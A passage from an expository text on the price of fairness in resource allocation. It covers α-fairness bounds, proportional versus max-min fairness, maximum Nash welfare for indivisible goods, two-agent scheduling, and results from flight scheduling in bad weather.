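The logarithm is one of many functions that a planner could apply to the utilities before adding them up. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, study a family of rules called α-fairness, in which the planner chooses a number α ≥ 0 and maximises

u₁^(1−α)/(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)/(1−α).

At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of logarithms replaces it. The logarithm fits because the slope of each term is 1/u^α, which at α = 1 is 1/u, the slope of the logarithm. The economist Anthony Atkinson studied such functions in 1970, adapting a measure of people's dislike of risk into a measure of society's dislike of inequality.

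If one player has half as much utility as another, an extra unit for the poorer player counts 2^α times as much. In the earlier example of players with utilities of 10 and 2, the planner gives the richer player another unit if the poorer one loses less than (2/10)^α. That limit is 0.45 at α = 0.5, 0.2 under proportional fairness and 0.04 at α = 2. As α grows, the limit falls towards zero and the rule approaches max-min fairness.

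If every user of a network sends a file of the same size, the rule with α = 2 minimises the total time the transfers take, because each file's time is proportional to 1/u, where u is the user's sending rate. *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control* (Wang, 2005) reports that the Internet protocol TCP Reno divides capacity roughly by this rule, while another version, TCP Vegas, follows proportional fairness.

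On the machine with jobs of 45 minutes and an hour, the allocations are as follows.

| α | Minutes for player 1 | u₁ | u₂ | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 45 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 34.3 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 1.19 | 4.8% |
| 1 (proportionally fair) | 30 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 7.6% |
| No limit (max-min fair) | 25.7 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 8.6% |

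As long as no job is finished, a job of length c gets machine time in proportion to c^(1−1/α). Proportional fairness (α = 1) therefore gives every job equal time. Shorter jobs get more time than longer ones when α is below 1, and less when it is above 1.

### The bound for every α

For a convex and compact utility set and n players with equal maximum achievable utilities, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that for every α above zero

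price of fairness ≤ 1 − the smallest value of (x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x), for x from 1 to n.

The theorem's fraction can be derived from the machine example. Suppose x players have jobs of 1/x hours, which together fill the hour, and the other n − x have jobs of a full hour. The utilitarian planner finishes the short jobs, for a total utility of x. Under α-fairness, a short job gets x^(1/α) times the utility s of a long one. The allocation uses the whole hour, so s = 1/(x^(1/α) + n − x), and the fair total is s × (x^(1+1/α) + n − x). Dividing this by x gives the fraction.

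At α = 1, the numerator is x² + n − x and the denominator simplifies to nx. The fraction becomes x/n + 1/x − 1/n, the expression from the proof of the 2011 bound, and its smallest value is (2√n − 1)/n. As α grows without limit, 1/α goes to zero and the fraction becomes n/(x(n + 1 − x)). The denominator is greatest at x = (n + 1)/2, which gives

price of max-min fairness ≤ 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

As with the 2011 bound, the worst x may not be a whole number, so the actual price can fall slightly short of the bound. Bertsimas and colleagues constructed problems with two kinds of player for a range of α and n and compared the price of fairness in each with the bound. The average gap was 0.005, or half a percentage point, and the largest was 0.023.

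### Max-min fairness

The max-min planner raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The later steps matter when there are three or more players. Suppose two players share a machine and the third has a machine alone. Stopping after the first step could leave all three with half a job done, although the third could finish without taking machine time from the others.

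Bertsimas and colleagues had already proved the max-min bound in 2011 by a separate argument, which is short when put in terms of jobs on a machine. Let φ be the highest utility that all players can have at once. As in the proof for proportional fairness, a flat surface touching the utility set at the point where everyone has φ turns the problem into one of jobs that each take at most an hour. Completing the fraction φ of every job fills the machine's one hour, so all the jobs together would take 1/φ hours. The utilitarian planner must therefore leave at least 1/φ − 1 hours of work undone. Since no job is longer than an hour, the unfinished fractions of the jobs add up to at least 1/φ − 1, so T ≤ n + 1 − 1/φ. The fair total is at least nφ. The ratio of nφ to n + 1 − 1/φ is smallest at φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

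For every n, some problem reaches this bound. With nine players, the worst case has five jobs of 12 minutes and four of an hour, with 60 minutes to share. Max-min fairness gives everyone a utility of 1/5, for a total of 9/5 instead of the maximum of 5, a loss of 64%. The long jobs use 48 of the 60 minutes because each gets five times as much time as a short job.

| Players | Bound for proportional fairness | Bound for max-min fairness |
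|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% |

When the number of players n is large, proportional fairness guarantees about 2/√n of the maximum total utility, and max-min fairness guarantees about 4/n. Quadrupling the number of players therefore halves the first guarantee and quarters the second. For other values of α, the guaranteed share shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)), or n^(−2/3) at α = 2.

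The advantage of proportional fairness over max-min fairness is much smaller if the players' maximum utilities can differ. Cao and colleagues also found the exact max-min bound for unequal maxima. They show that if one player's maximum is far above everyone else's, both rules guarantee only a share of order 1/n of the maximum total utility, so their worst-case losses approach 100% at the same rate as the number of players n grows.

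That result applies when max-min fairness compares each player's utility as a fraction of that player's maximum, as in the 2011 paper. On the wireless channel with rates of 10 and 1 megabits per second, equal fractions give each user half the time and lose 45% of total utility. If the planner equalises the rates themselves, both users get 0.91 megabits per second and the loss is 82%. Proportional fairness is the only member of the α family that gives the same allocation whether utility is measured as a rate or as a fraction of the maximum, so a planner who chooses any other α also has to choose between these measures.

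### The price of efficiency

A lower α keeps total utility higher but leaves the worst-off player with less. Bertsimas and colleagues measure this second loss by the price of efficiency, which is the relative fall in the lowest utility that any player receives, compared with the max-min fair allocation. The max-min fair allocation has a price of efficiency of zero by design, because they wanted a measure by which it always scores best. This ruled out common measures of inequality such as the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient. If the only options are (0.5, 0.5, 0.87) and (0.45, 0.55, 0.72), the first is max-min fair, but the second has the lower standard deviation and Gini coefficient because its utilities are closer together.

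Under the same assumptions as before, the bound is

price of efficiency ≤ 1 − the smallest value of ((n − 1)x + x^(1−α)) / (n − 1 + x^(1−α)), for x from ξ to 1,

where ξ is the number between 0 and 1 that solves n − 1 + ξ^(−α)(ξ − 1) = 0. The worst case has one player with an hour-long job and n − 1 players with equal shorter jobs, and x is the utility of the one as a fraction of the utility of each of the others. The lower limit ξ is the point at which the shorter jobs are finished. This bound is exact for every n and α.

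For α = 1 and n = 4, the equation for ξ is 3 + (ξ − 1)/ξ = 0, so ξ = 1/4. The fraction becomes (3x + 1)/4, which has a minimum of 7/16 at x = 1/4. The price of efficiency is therefore at most 9/16, or 56.3%.

The loss reaches this figure when four players share one hour on a machine, three with 15-minute jobs and one with an hour-long job. The proportionally fair planner gives each player 15 minutes, which finishes the short jobs and a quarter of the long one. The max-min planner completes 4/7 of every job. The worst-off player therefore gets 1/4 under proportional fairness instead of 4/7, a relative fall of 9/16.

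The same calculation for n players at α = 1 gives (1 − 1/n)², while the bound on the price of fairness is (1 − 1/√n)². With 100 players, proportional fairness can leave the worst-off player with 98% less than max-min fairness would provide. For general α, the share of the max-min amount that the worst-off player is guaranteed shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α), so it declines more slowly when α is larger.

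### Choosing α

The two bounds move in opposite directions as α rises. For four players they are:

| α | Price of fairness, at most | Price of efficiency, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 18.3% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 29.9% | 32.0% |
| 3 | 31.8% | 21.5% |
| No limit | 36% | 0% |

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest two ways to choose α from such figures. The planner can set a limit on one loss and minimise the other, or can make the two bounds equal.

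To illustrate the limit method, they consider a planner with four parties who will accept a loss of at most 20% of total utility. They read off an α of about 1 in one passage and about 0.5 in another. The first value is too high, because their theorem allows a loss of 25% at α = 1. The bound reaches 20% at an α of just under 0.6. For a planner who will accept a 20% fall in the worst-off player's utility, they suggest an α of about 3, which agrees with the formula.

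The limit method works poorly in large groups. With 100 players, limiting the loss of total utility to 20% requires an α below 0.1, which guarantees the worst-off player practically nothing. Yet the loss in the planner's actual problem might be small under every rule. In some of the air traffic data that Bertsimas and colleagues analysed, even max-min fairness would have kept the loss within 20%.

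Balancing the two bounds gives an α of about 2 for four players, as they say. This value changes little with group size. It is about 1.65 for 100 players and tends to about 1.62, the solution of 1/α = α/(α + 1), as the group grows. But with 100 players, both bounds are then close to 88%, so neither guarantees much.

A more serious difficulty is that the two bounds come from different problems. In the example with three 15-minute jobs and one of an hour, proportional fairness reduces the worst-off player's utility by 56% but doesn't reduce the total, because the utilitarian allocation is the same. With two jobs of 30 minutes and two of an hour, it reduces both the total and the worst-off player's utility by 25%. A planner who balanced the actual losses would choose an α slightly above 3 in the first problem and α = 1 in the second. The recommended value of 2 is a reasonable compromise, but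 it doesn't balance the losses in either problem. There is also no obvious reason why a 30% loss of total utility should matter exactly as much as a 30% loss for one player.

Bertsimas and colleagues prefer worst-case figures because, if a regulator chose α from past data, the parties would argue over which days to include, and an unprecedented event could make the choice a bad one. A value that depends only on the number of parties avoids this dispute and can stay in place for years. These are good reasons to fix the rule in advance, but they don't show that the bounds predict the losses. Someone who knows more about the problem than the convexity of its utility set can compute a tighter pair of curves.

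They also advise a planner with four parties to consider only values of α between about 0.5 and 2, or one of the two extremes. Above 2, moving to max-min fairness adds only about six percentage points to the bound on the price of fairness and removes the loss to the worst-off player. The argument for replacing values below 0.5 with zero is weaker. Moving from 0.5 to 0 lowers the bound on the price of fairness by 18.3 percentage points but raises the bound on the price of efficiency by 17.5. The worst-off player is guaranteed 17.5% of the max-min level at α = 0.5 but may get nothing at α = 0.

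### When more fairness raises the total

In the machine example, total utility falls steadily as α rises. This happens in every convex problem with two players, because a larger α moves the allocation along the boundary of the utility set towards equal utilities and away from the utilitarian point. Researchers had found the same pattern in many networks with more players, but *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control* (Tang, Wang and Low, 2006) gave the first counter-example, which Wang also describes in detail.

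Their network has five links in a row. The first two have capacity 10 and the other three have capacity 1,000. Each link carries one short flow that uses no other link. Flow A crosses the two small links, and flow B crosses the second small link and all three large ones. The short flows take whatever capacity A and B leave. Each unit of A displaces two units of short traffic, a net loss of 1, and each unit of B displaces four, a net loss of 3. Total traffic is therefore 3,020 − A − 3B.

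| Rule | Flow A | Flow B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 | 3,020 |
| α = 1 | 2.51 | 3.73 | 3,006.32 |
| α = 2 | 3.09 | 3.45 | 3,006.55 |
| Max-min fair | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3,006.67 |

Flow A is worse off than B under proportional fairness because it needs both of the scarce links. A larger α favours A and reduces B's rate, since the two share a link. B uses more capacity overall, so reducing its rate frees enough capacity on the large links to raise the total. Wang found that the total is lowest at an α of about 0.95 and rises as α increases further.

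This does not contradict the bounds, which limit the largest price that any problem can have at a given α. That maximum can rise with α while the price in one problem falls. The price is measured against the utilitarian total of 3,020, the highest total possible. In this network, the price is 0.45% at α = 1 and 0.44% under max-min fairness. The theorem for equal maxima does not cover this network, since some flows could reach 1,000 and others only 10.

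The gain in the example is about 0.01% of the total. Wang shows that the gain in this network can never exceed 5 units, half the capacity of a small link, but leaves open whether it is always small in other networks. The effect cannot occur if every link has its own short flow and there is either only one longer flow or two longer flows that cross the same number of links. The earlier examples that suggested the effect never occurs all meet these conditions.

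### Where Nash's solution lies between the extremes

With two players, Nash's solution lies on the boundary between the utilitarian point and the egalitarian point, where utilities are equal, or coincides with one of them. Which of the two it is closer to depends on how one measures closeness. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (Rachmilevitch, 2015) proves formal versions of the claim in its title. One method divides the boundary between the two points into two parts, and the Nash point falls in the part nearer the utilitarian end.

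Rachmilevitch notes that Horace Brock took the opposite view in 1979. When two people divide a pie, Nash's solution makes the ratio of their utilities equal to the ratio of their marginal utilities, the extra utility each would gain from a little more pie. Brock saw this as a form of equality. In a later paper, *The Nash bargaining solution*, Rachmilevitch proposes a sense of closeness in which Nash's solution is closer to the utilitarian point if this common ratio is below one and closer to the egalitarian point if it is above one.

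In the machine example the ratio is (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, which puts the Nash point closer to the egalitarian end. Comparing minutes gives the same result, since player 1's 30 minutes are closer to the egalitarian 25.7 than to the utilitarian 45. Swapping the order of the players changes the ratio to 3/4, so the test needs a convention for which player comes first.

In *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution*, Rachmilevitch also considers the requirement that if new options lower either the total utility or the lowest utility, the other must rise. With two players, every rule that maximises a symmetric and strictly concave function of the utilities meets this requirement, including α-fairness for every finite α above zero. With three or more players, every such rule violates it. Under the logarithmic rule with three players, new options can therefore lower the total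 without raising the lowest utility, or lower the lowest utility without raising the total.

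## Indivisible goods and other problems where the utility set is not convex

Suppose two players face only three possible outcomes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (ε, ε), where ε is a small positive number. Bertsimas and colleagues use this example to show why their bounds need convexity. The products of the utilities are 0, 0 and ε², so a planner who maximises the sum of logarithms picks (ε, ε). This gives a total of 2ε, while the greatest possible total is 1, so the price of fairness is 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.01 the planner loses 98% of the total utility, and the loss approaches 100% as ε shrinks. Cao and colleagues proved that on convex sets, two players with equal maximum utilities never lose more than 6.7%.

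The outcome (ε, ε) has the greatest product but fails the fairness condition. With ε = 0.01, moving to (1, 0) would raise player 1's utility by 9,900% and lower player 2's by 100%. Nicosia and colleagues use "proportionally fair" only for outcomes that meet the condition, so by their definition this problem has no proportionally fair outcome. Researchers who study indivisible goods use "maximum Nash welfare" for the greatest product, whether or not the condition holds. On convex sets, the two terms describe the same outcome.

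### Fairness before and after a lottery

If the planner can toss a fair coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1), each player has an expected utility of 1/2. Lotteries over the three outcomes fill in the triangle between them, and when ε is below 1/2, the point in it with the greatest product is (1/2, 1/2). Its total is 1, so the price falls from nearly 100% to zero. When ε is 1/2 or more, the planner needs no lottery, because (ε, ε) already has the greatest total.

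The coin toss is fair beforehand, but once the coin lands one player has everything and the other has nothing, which is the result the logarithm is supposed to rule out. The toss solves the problem because the planner takes the logarithm of each player's expected utility. A planner who took the logarithm of the final utilities and then averaged over the toss would give the lottery a score of minus infinity and choose (ε, ε) instead. One compromise is to use (ε, ε) half the time and toss the coin the other half. This cuts each player's risk of ending up with nothing from 50% to 25%, but the expected loss of total utility is half of what it would be if the planner always used (ε, ε).

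The loser may also ask for another toss, since their claim is as good as it was before the draw and the rule applied afresh would again recommend even chances. The planner's best reply is that both players would have accepted the toss in advance, because each prefers an even chance of 1 to a certain 0.01. That reply works only if the planner can hold them to the result. If the same choice comes up every day, as it might with a shared machine but not with a house, the players can take turns instead of relying on luck.

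### Maximum Nash welfare for indivisible goods

Indivisible goods produce the same problem in a less artificial form. Suppose ten people each divide 1,000 points among ten goods according to how much they value each good. Person 1 puts all 1,000 points on good 1. Person 2 puts 999 on good 1 and one on good 2, person 3 puts 999 on good 2 and one on good 3, and so on up to person 10, who puts 999 on good 9 and one on good 10.

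Only one allocation gives everyone something, because person 1 must get good 1, which leaves good 2 for person 2, good 3 for person 3, and so on. This is the maximum Nash welfare allocation, and its total is 1,000 + 9 = 1,009 points. If person 2 gets nothing, persons 3 to 10 can all have the goods they want most, and the total is 8,993. Giving person 2 one point therefore lowers the utility of each of those eight people by nearly 1,000 points, and the price of fairness is 88.8%.

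The construction comes from *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, which uses n players and a small value ε in place of the single point. Each player's value for all the goods together is scaled to 1. As ε shrinks, total utility under maximum Nash welfare approaches 1, while the greatest possible total approaches n − 1.

The loss cannot be much worse than this, because every maximum Nash welfare allocation has a total utility of at least 1. Suppose the total were below 1. Each player values all the bundles together at 1, which is more than their combined value to their owners, so each player must value someone else's bundle more than its owner does. Draw an arrow from every player to the owner of such a bundle. Since every player has an outgoing arrow, following the arrows eventually leads round a loop. Let each player in the loop take the bundle their arrow points to. Each of these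 bundles is now worth more than it was to its previous owner, and nobody outside the loop is affected. The new utilities are the old ones with some raised and some exchanged between players. Either their product is greater or fewer players have nothing, and neither is possible if the original allocation had maximum Nash welfare.

No player can get more than 1, so the greatest total is at most n, and the price is at most 1 − 1/n. This is the same crude bound as for convex sets, but here it is almost exact.

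| Players | Worst price, divisible goods | Worst price, indivisible goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | between 14.8% and 20% |
| 3 | 16.7% | between 50% and 66.7% |
| 4 | 25% | between 66.7% and 75% |
| 9 | 44.4% | between 87.5% and 88.9% |
| 100 | 81% | about 99% |

For divisible goods, the maximum total utility is at most n/(2√n − 1) times the total under proportional fairness, or about √n/2 times when n is large. For indivisible goods, this factor can come arbitrarily close to n − 1. With 100 players, the factor is at most about 5.3 for divisible goods but can approach 99 for indivisible goods.

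Lotteries remove most of this difference. When values are additive, a 30% chance of a good is worth as much in expectation as 30% of a divisible one, so the bound for divisible goods also applies to expected totals. In the chain of ten people, the planner would toss a coin between persons 1 and 2 for good 1 and give persons 3 to 10 the goods they want. The expected total is 8,992.5 points, half a point below the maximum.

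The difference also disappears when every good is small. If goods are divisible, some proportionally fair division splits at most n − 1 of them between players. If the planner then gives each of these goods whole to one of the players who share it, nobody loses more than the value of n − 1 goods. For a fixed number of players, the maximum Nash welfare allocation therefore approaches the divisible one as the largest value anyone places on a single good shrinks. In the chain, however, nearly all of each player's utility depends on one good.

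### Two players

The chain produces no loss with two players, so *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* uses another example, in which player 1 values three goods at 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and player 2 values them at 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7.

| Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods 1 and 2 | Good 3 | 2/7 | 27/21 |
| Good 2 | Goods 1 and 3 | 2/7 | 25/21 |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 2/7 | 23/21 |

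All three allocations tie for the greatest product of utilities. If player 2 valued good 2 very slightly more and good 1 very slightly less, only the allocation with the smallest total utility would still have the greatest product. The price would then be just under 4/27, or about 14.8%.

The upper limit of 20% follows from two cases. If the greatest total is at most 5/4, the loss is at most 20% because the Nash total is at least 1. If the greatest total exceeds 5/4, both players have more than 1/4 in the utilitarian allocation, since neither can have more than 1, so one utility is less than four times the other. The product of utilities in the Nash allocation is at least as large as in the utilitarian one, and two numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal. If the utilitarian utilities were in a ratio of four to one, such as 1 and 1/4, the total could therefore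 fall from 5/4 to no less than 1, a loss of 20%, and smaller ratios give smaller losses. The paper leaves open the exact limit, which lies between 14.8% and 20%.

Max-min fairness can lose a third of the total in problems of this size with two indivisible goods, and in larger groups its worst case grows at the same rate as that of maximum Nash welfare. In the chain, only one allocation gives everyone something, so both rules choose it. With indivisible goods, proportional fairness therefore largely loses the advantage over max-min fairness that it has in large groups with divisible goods.

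### When someone must get nothing

If there are more players than goods, every allocation leaves someone with a utility of zero. Every product is then zero and every sum of logarithms is minus infinity, so all allocations tie under the rule as stated so far. In the usual extension, the planner first gives a positive utility to as many players as possible, and then maximises the product of those players' utilities.

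This can make the price jump when valuations barely change. Suppose the ten people in the chain had put no points on their second choices and 1,000 on their first. Good 10 would then be worthless to everyone, so at most nine people could get anything they valued. The rule would serve nine of them, for a total of 9,000 points, and the price would be zero. Putting a single point on each second choice raises the price to 88.8%. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore check whether very small values reflect real preferences or a reluctance to write zero.

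### What the lost utility buys

In the chain, the allocation with the greatest total utility is also fair by a common standard for indivisible goods, called envy-freeness up to one good. An allocation meets this standard if any envy that one person has of another would disappear once some single good was removed from the envied bundle. The allocation with the greatest total leaves person 2 with nothing, so person 2 envies person 1, but person 1 has only one good, and removing it would end the envy.

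*Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2020) gives an algorithm that always finds an allocation that is envy-free up to one good, meaning that no player would prefer another's bundle if one suitable good were removed from it. The allocation's total utility is at least a constant multiple of 1/√n of the greatest possible, and no algorithm can guarantee a better order. The paper proves the same order for allocations that give each player at least half of their maximin share, which is the most the player could secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and taking the worst one. Losses that grow in proportion to n therefore come from maximising the product of utilities, since these other standards of fairness lose much less utility.

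*On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) uses a similar chain to compare maximum Nash welfare with the harmonic rule, which counts a utility of u points as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/u instead of the logarithm of u. The first point adds 1, and 999 points add about 7.5. In the example with ten people, the harmonic rule therefore leaves person 2 with nothing and maximises the total. The harmonic rule also guarantees envy-freeness up to one good whenever all values are whole numbers, as on the fair-division website Spliddit, where users divide 1,000 points among the goods.

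Once values can be any numbers, only maximum Nash welfare, among rules that maximise a continuous, increasing function of the utilities, guarantees envy-freeness up to k goods in all problems where everyone can get something. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) proves this for every fixed k, however large. The result also holds for a weaker requirement, that each player would reach 1/n of their value for all the goods if they received k more.

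The proof recovers the fairness condition. With two players and any positive utilities x₁ and x₂, the planner divides 2L identical goods, each worth x₁/L to player 1 and x₂/L to player 2. If each player must get at least L − k goods, the utilities approach (x₁, x₂) as L grows, for any fixed k. The planner could have divided the goods in any other proportion, giving utilities y₁ and y₂ with y₁/x₁ + y₂/x₂ = 2. The rule must therefore rank (x₁, x₂) at least as high as every such point.

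Raising one utility by a tiny percentage and lowering the other by the same percentage gives a new point on this line, so its score is no higher. Repeating this step many times multiplies one utility by some factor and divides the other by the same factor, still without raising the score. The same argument in reverse shows that the score cannot fall either. All points with the same product therefore have the same score, so the rule is maximum Nash welfare.

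Other members of the α-fairness family can split identical goods unevenly when players value them differently. Suppose 110 identical goods are worth 1 each to player 1 and 100 each to player 2. With α = 2, the planner gives 100 goods to player 1 and only 10 to player 2, to make up for player 1's low values. Maximum Nash welfare gives each player 55.

That example depends on the players' different scales. If everyone's values add up to 1, identical goods are worth the same to everyone, and maximising the sum of any strictly concave function of the utilities divides them evenly. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen show that scaling does not help much in general. With three or more players and scaled values, maximum Nash welfare is still the only rule that maximises a sum of some function of the utilities and always achieves envy-freeness up to one good. With two players, other such rules do so too.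 A planner who can restrict people to whole-number points therefore has good reason to consider the harmonic rule, but guaranteeing envy-freeness up to one good for arbitrary values means accepting the worst case in the table.

Maximising the product of utilities does not work when some items are burdens, such as chores, because utilities can then be negative. Envy-freeness up to one item still makes sense, but requiring it can greatly reduce total utility. *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026) constructs problems for two players who agree on which items are burdens and both value the whole set at 1. For each whole number k ≥ 2, one of these problems has a maximum total utility of (k + 4)/3, but no allocation that is envy-free up to one item has a total above 5/3. The loss is two thirds at k = 11 and approaches 100% as k grows.

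### Two players who share a fixed capacity

The size of the indivisible pieces also determines how much two players can lose when they share a limited capacity. Nicosia and colleagues study two players who each want to pack as much weight as possible from their own items into a shared space. For example, suppose a lorry carries 10 tonnes, player A has a 10-tonne crate and a smaller one, and player B has one 0.1-tonne crate. The planner can load either A's large crate alone or the two small crates together.

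If A's smaller crate weighs 5 tonnes, the product is greatest when it is loaded with B's crate, for a total of 5.1 tonnes and a price of 49%. This allocation just meets the fairness condition, since switching to the large crate would double A's load and leave B with nothing. If the smaller crate weighs 1 tonne, the planner still loads the two small crates, but the total falls to 1.1 tonnes and the price rises to 89%. Switching would now raise A's load by 900%, so the fairness condition fails, and the 50% limit on the price for two players, which depends on that condition, no longer applies.

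Limiting the weight of the crates restores a bound on the loss. If no crate weighs more than 1 tonne, any allocation that loads 9 tonnes or less has room for another crate and can be improved. Every allocation that wastes nothing therefore loses at most 10%, including the one with the greatest product. In general, the loss is at most the weight of the largest crate as a share of the capacity. For max-min fairness, Nicosia and colleagues found the exact maximum loss when the largest crate takes up at least half of the capacity. It is 50% when that crate takes up no more than two thirds of the capacity, 75% when it takes up 80%, and approaches 100% as the crate's weight approaches the full capacity.

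The two rules can also differ when both players may claim any crate. Suppose the lorry can carry 9 tonnes and there are two crates of 3.1 tonnes and three of 3 tonnes. Max-min fairness gives each player a 3.1-tonne crate, which leaves too little room for another, so the lorry carries 6.2 tonnes. Maximising the product gives one player two 3-tonne crates and the other player one, which fills the lorry. Max-min fairness therefore loses 31% of the total utility, while maximum Nash welfare loses none.

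### Two users of one machine

The machine in the earlier examples could stop one job and start another at any moment. *Price of Fairness in Two-Agent Single-Machine Scheduling Problems* (Agnetis, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies jobs that must run without interruption. In one of its problems, user A wants a low sum of completion times for many jobs, and user B wants to finish everything as early as possible or, more generally, to overrun a due date by as little as possible. Each user's utility is the time saved compared with the worst reasonable schedule for that user.

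Suppose A has ten jobs of one hour and B has one job of 20 hours. Each of A's jobs that runs before B's job saves A 20 hours, and each that runs after it saves B one hour. The total saving is greatest, at 200 hours, when all of A's jobs go first. The proportionally fair schedule puts five of A's jobs before B's and five after, which saves A 100 hours and B five, for a total of 105. The price is 47.5%, and it approaches 50% as B's job gets longer. Agnetis and colleagues prove that 50% is the exact limit for proportionally fair schedules, even if the planner counts an hour saved by B as worth more or less than one saved by A.

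A proportionally fair schedule may not exist, however. When all of A's jobs have the same length and there is no due date, one exists only if A has an even number of jobs. Suppose A has three jobs of 20 hours, one of them a minute longer than the others, and B has one job of an hour. Running B's job first gives the greatest total saving, about 60 hours. The schedule with the greatest product of savings runs two of A's jobs first, then B's job, then A's longest. It saves A two hours and B about 20, so the total is 63% lower. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which maximises the smaller of the two users' fractions of their best possible saving, picks the same schedule. Agnetis and colleagues prove a tight bound of two thirds on the loss under that rule.

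If both users want a low sum of completion times, even deciding whether a proportionally fair schedule exists is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. The proof gives both users identical sets of jobs. The schedules with the greatest total utility then run the jobs in pairs of equal length, shortest first, and the planner only chooses whose job goes first in each pair. The two users do equally well only if the planner can split the job lengths into two groups with the same sum, which is a classic hard problem.

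*Analyzing the price of fairness in scheduling problems with two agents* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers several problems in which both users have the same objective, such as finishing their own last job as early as possible. With that objective, the only sensible schedules run all of one user's jobs and then all of the other's, so whoever goes second saves nothing. The product of their savings is zero in either order, and only a lottery or taking turns can give both users a positive saving.

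Fair schedules typically lose far less utility than in the worst cases. Agnetis, Benini and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-off between utility and fairness in two-agent single-machine scheduling*, computed the best compromises between fairness and total utility for a large set of test problems in which both users wanted a low sum of completion times. In most of these problems, a very fair schedule lost only a very small part of the total utility.

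## The price measured in air traffic, communication networks and organ allocation

Researchers have also computed the price on recorded data and in detailed models of real systems. In 2012, Bertsimas and colleagues computed it for scheduling US flights in bad weather, the problem that had motivated their theory.

### Four airlines on two days of bad weather

At the time, the Federal Aviation Administration rationed slots by schedule, so flights kept their original order. Bertsimas and colleagues defined an airline's utility as the minutes of delay that a new schedule saves it compared with this rule. They counted a minute of delay in the air as 1.5 minutes on the ground, mainly because it burns more fuel.

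They scheduled about 4,000 flights by four airlines at 54 airports over one day, out of roughly 35,000 daily domestic flights in the US. Their model follows each flight through the airports and sectors of airspace on its route, and accounts for their capacity, the speed of the aircraft, and connections between flights that share an aircraft or crew. The data came from 13 May 2005 and 27 July 2006, when bad weather disrupted flights across the country. The table gives the results for the first day, in minutes.

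| | Delay under the existing rule | Saving, utilitarian | Saving, proportionally fair | Saving, max-min fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 13,985 | 0 | 892.5 | 967.5 |
| Airline 2 | 7,182 | 990 | 922.5 | 967.5 |
| Airline 3 | 15,239 | 990 | 922.5 | 967.5 |
| Airline 4 | 10,415 | 2,250 | 1,215 | 967.5 |
| Total | 46,821 | 4,230 | 3,952.5 | 3,870 |

The utilitarian schedule cuts total delay by 9%, but more than half of the saving goes to airline 4 and none to airline 1. The proportionally fair schedule gives up 277.5 of the 4,230 minutes saved, a price of 6.6%, while the price of max-min fairness is 8.5%. On 27 July the utilitarian schedule left two airlines with no saving, and the prices of proportional and max-min fairness were 5.2% and 5.6%.

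The bounds for four players with equal maximum utilities are 25% for proportional fairness and 36% for max-min fairness. They apply here because the four airlines' maximum possible savings were almost equal, with a standard deviation of 1.5% of the mean on the first day and 0.7% on the second.

The percentage depends on the baseline, as with any measure based on delay. The proportionally fair schedule for 13 May leaves 42,868.5 minutes of delay and the utilitarian schedule leaves 42,591, so the fair schedule has only 0.65% more delay.

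The fairness condition helps explain why the price is low. Moving from the fair to the utilitarian schedule on 13 May eliminates airline 1's saving, raises the savings of airlines 2 and 3 by 7.3% each and raises airline 4's by 85.2%. These changes sum to −0.2%, so the utilitarian schedule lies almost exactly on the supporting surface through the fair one. Along that surface, each extra minute saved for airline 1 reduces airline 4's saving by about 1.36 minutes. In the worst case for four players, each extra unit of utility for a player who needs more of the resource per unit takes two units from a player who needs less.

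On 27 July the percentage changes add up to +0.3%, which could not happen if the utility set were convex. The set is not exactly convex because flights are indivisible and the model moves them in discrete time steps. The violation is small, which suggests that convexity is a good approximation with thousands of flights.

Bertsimas and colleagues also tested their advice to use α = 2 with four parties, the value that balances the two worst-case bounds. On 13 May, α = 2 would have reduced the total saving by 7.6% and left the worst-off airline 3.9% below its max-min level. Under proportional fairness (α = 1), the two losses were 6.6% and 7.8%. A planner who knew the day's figures might therefore have preferred α = 1, but following the general advice would have reduced the total saving by only one more percentage point.

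### Counting passengers instead of flights

In a second version, Bertsimas and colleagues multiplied each flight's delay by the number of passengers on board. Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as airlines 1 and 2, so their maximum utilities were also about 1.6 times as high.

| Day and measure | Greatest total saving | Price of proportional fairness | Price of max-min fairness |
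|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May, flight delay | 4,230 minutes | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| 27 July, flight delay | 3,337.5 minutes | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| 13 May, passenger delay | 575,700 passenger-minutes | 22.7% | 30.9% |
| 27 July, passenger delay | 445,600 passenger-minutes | 21.3% | 26.8% |

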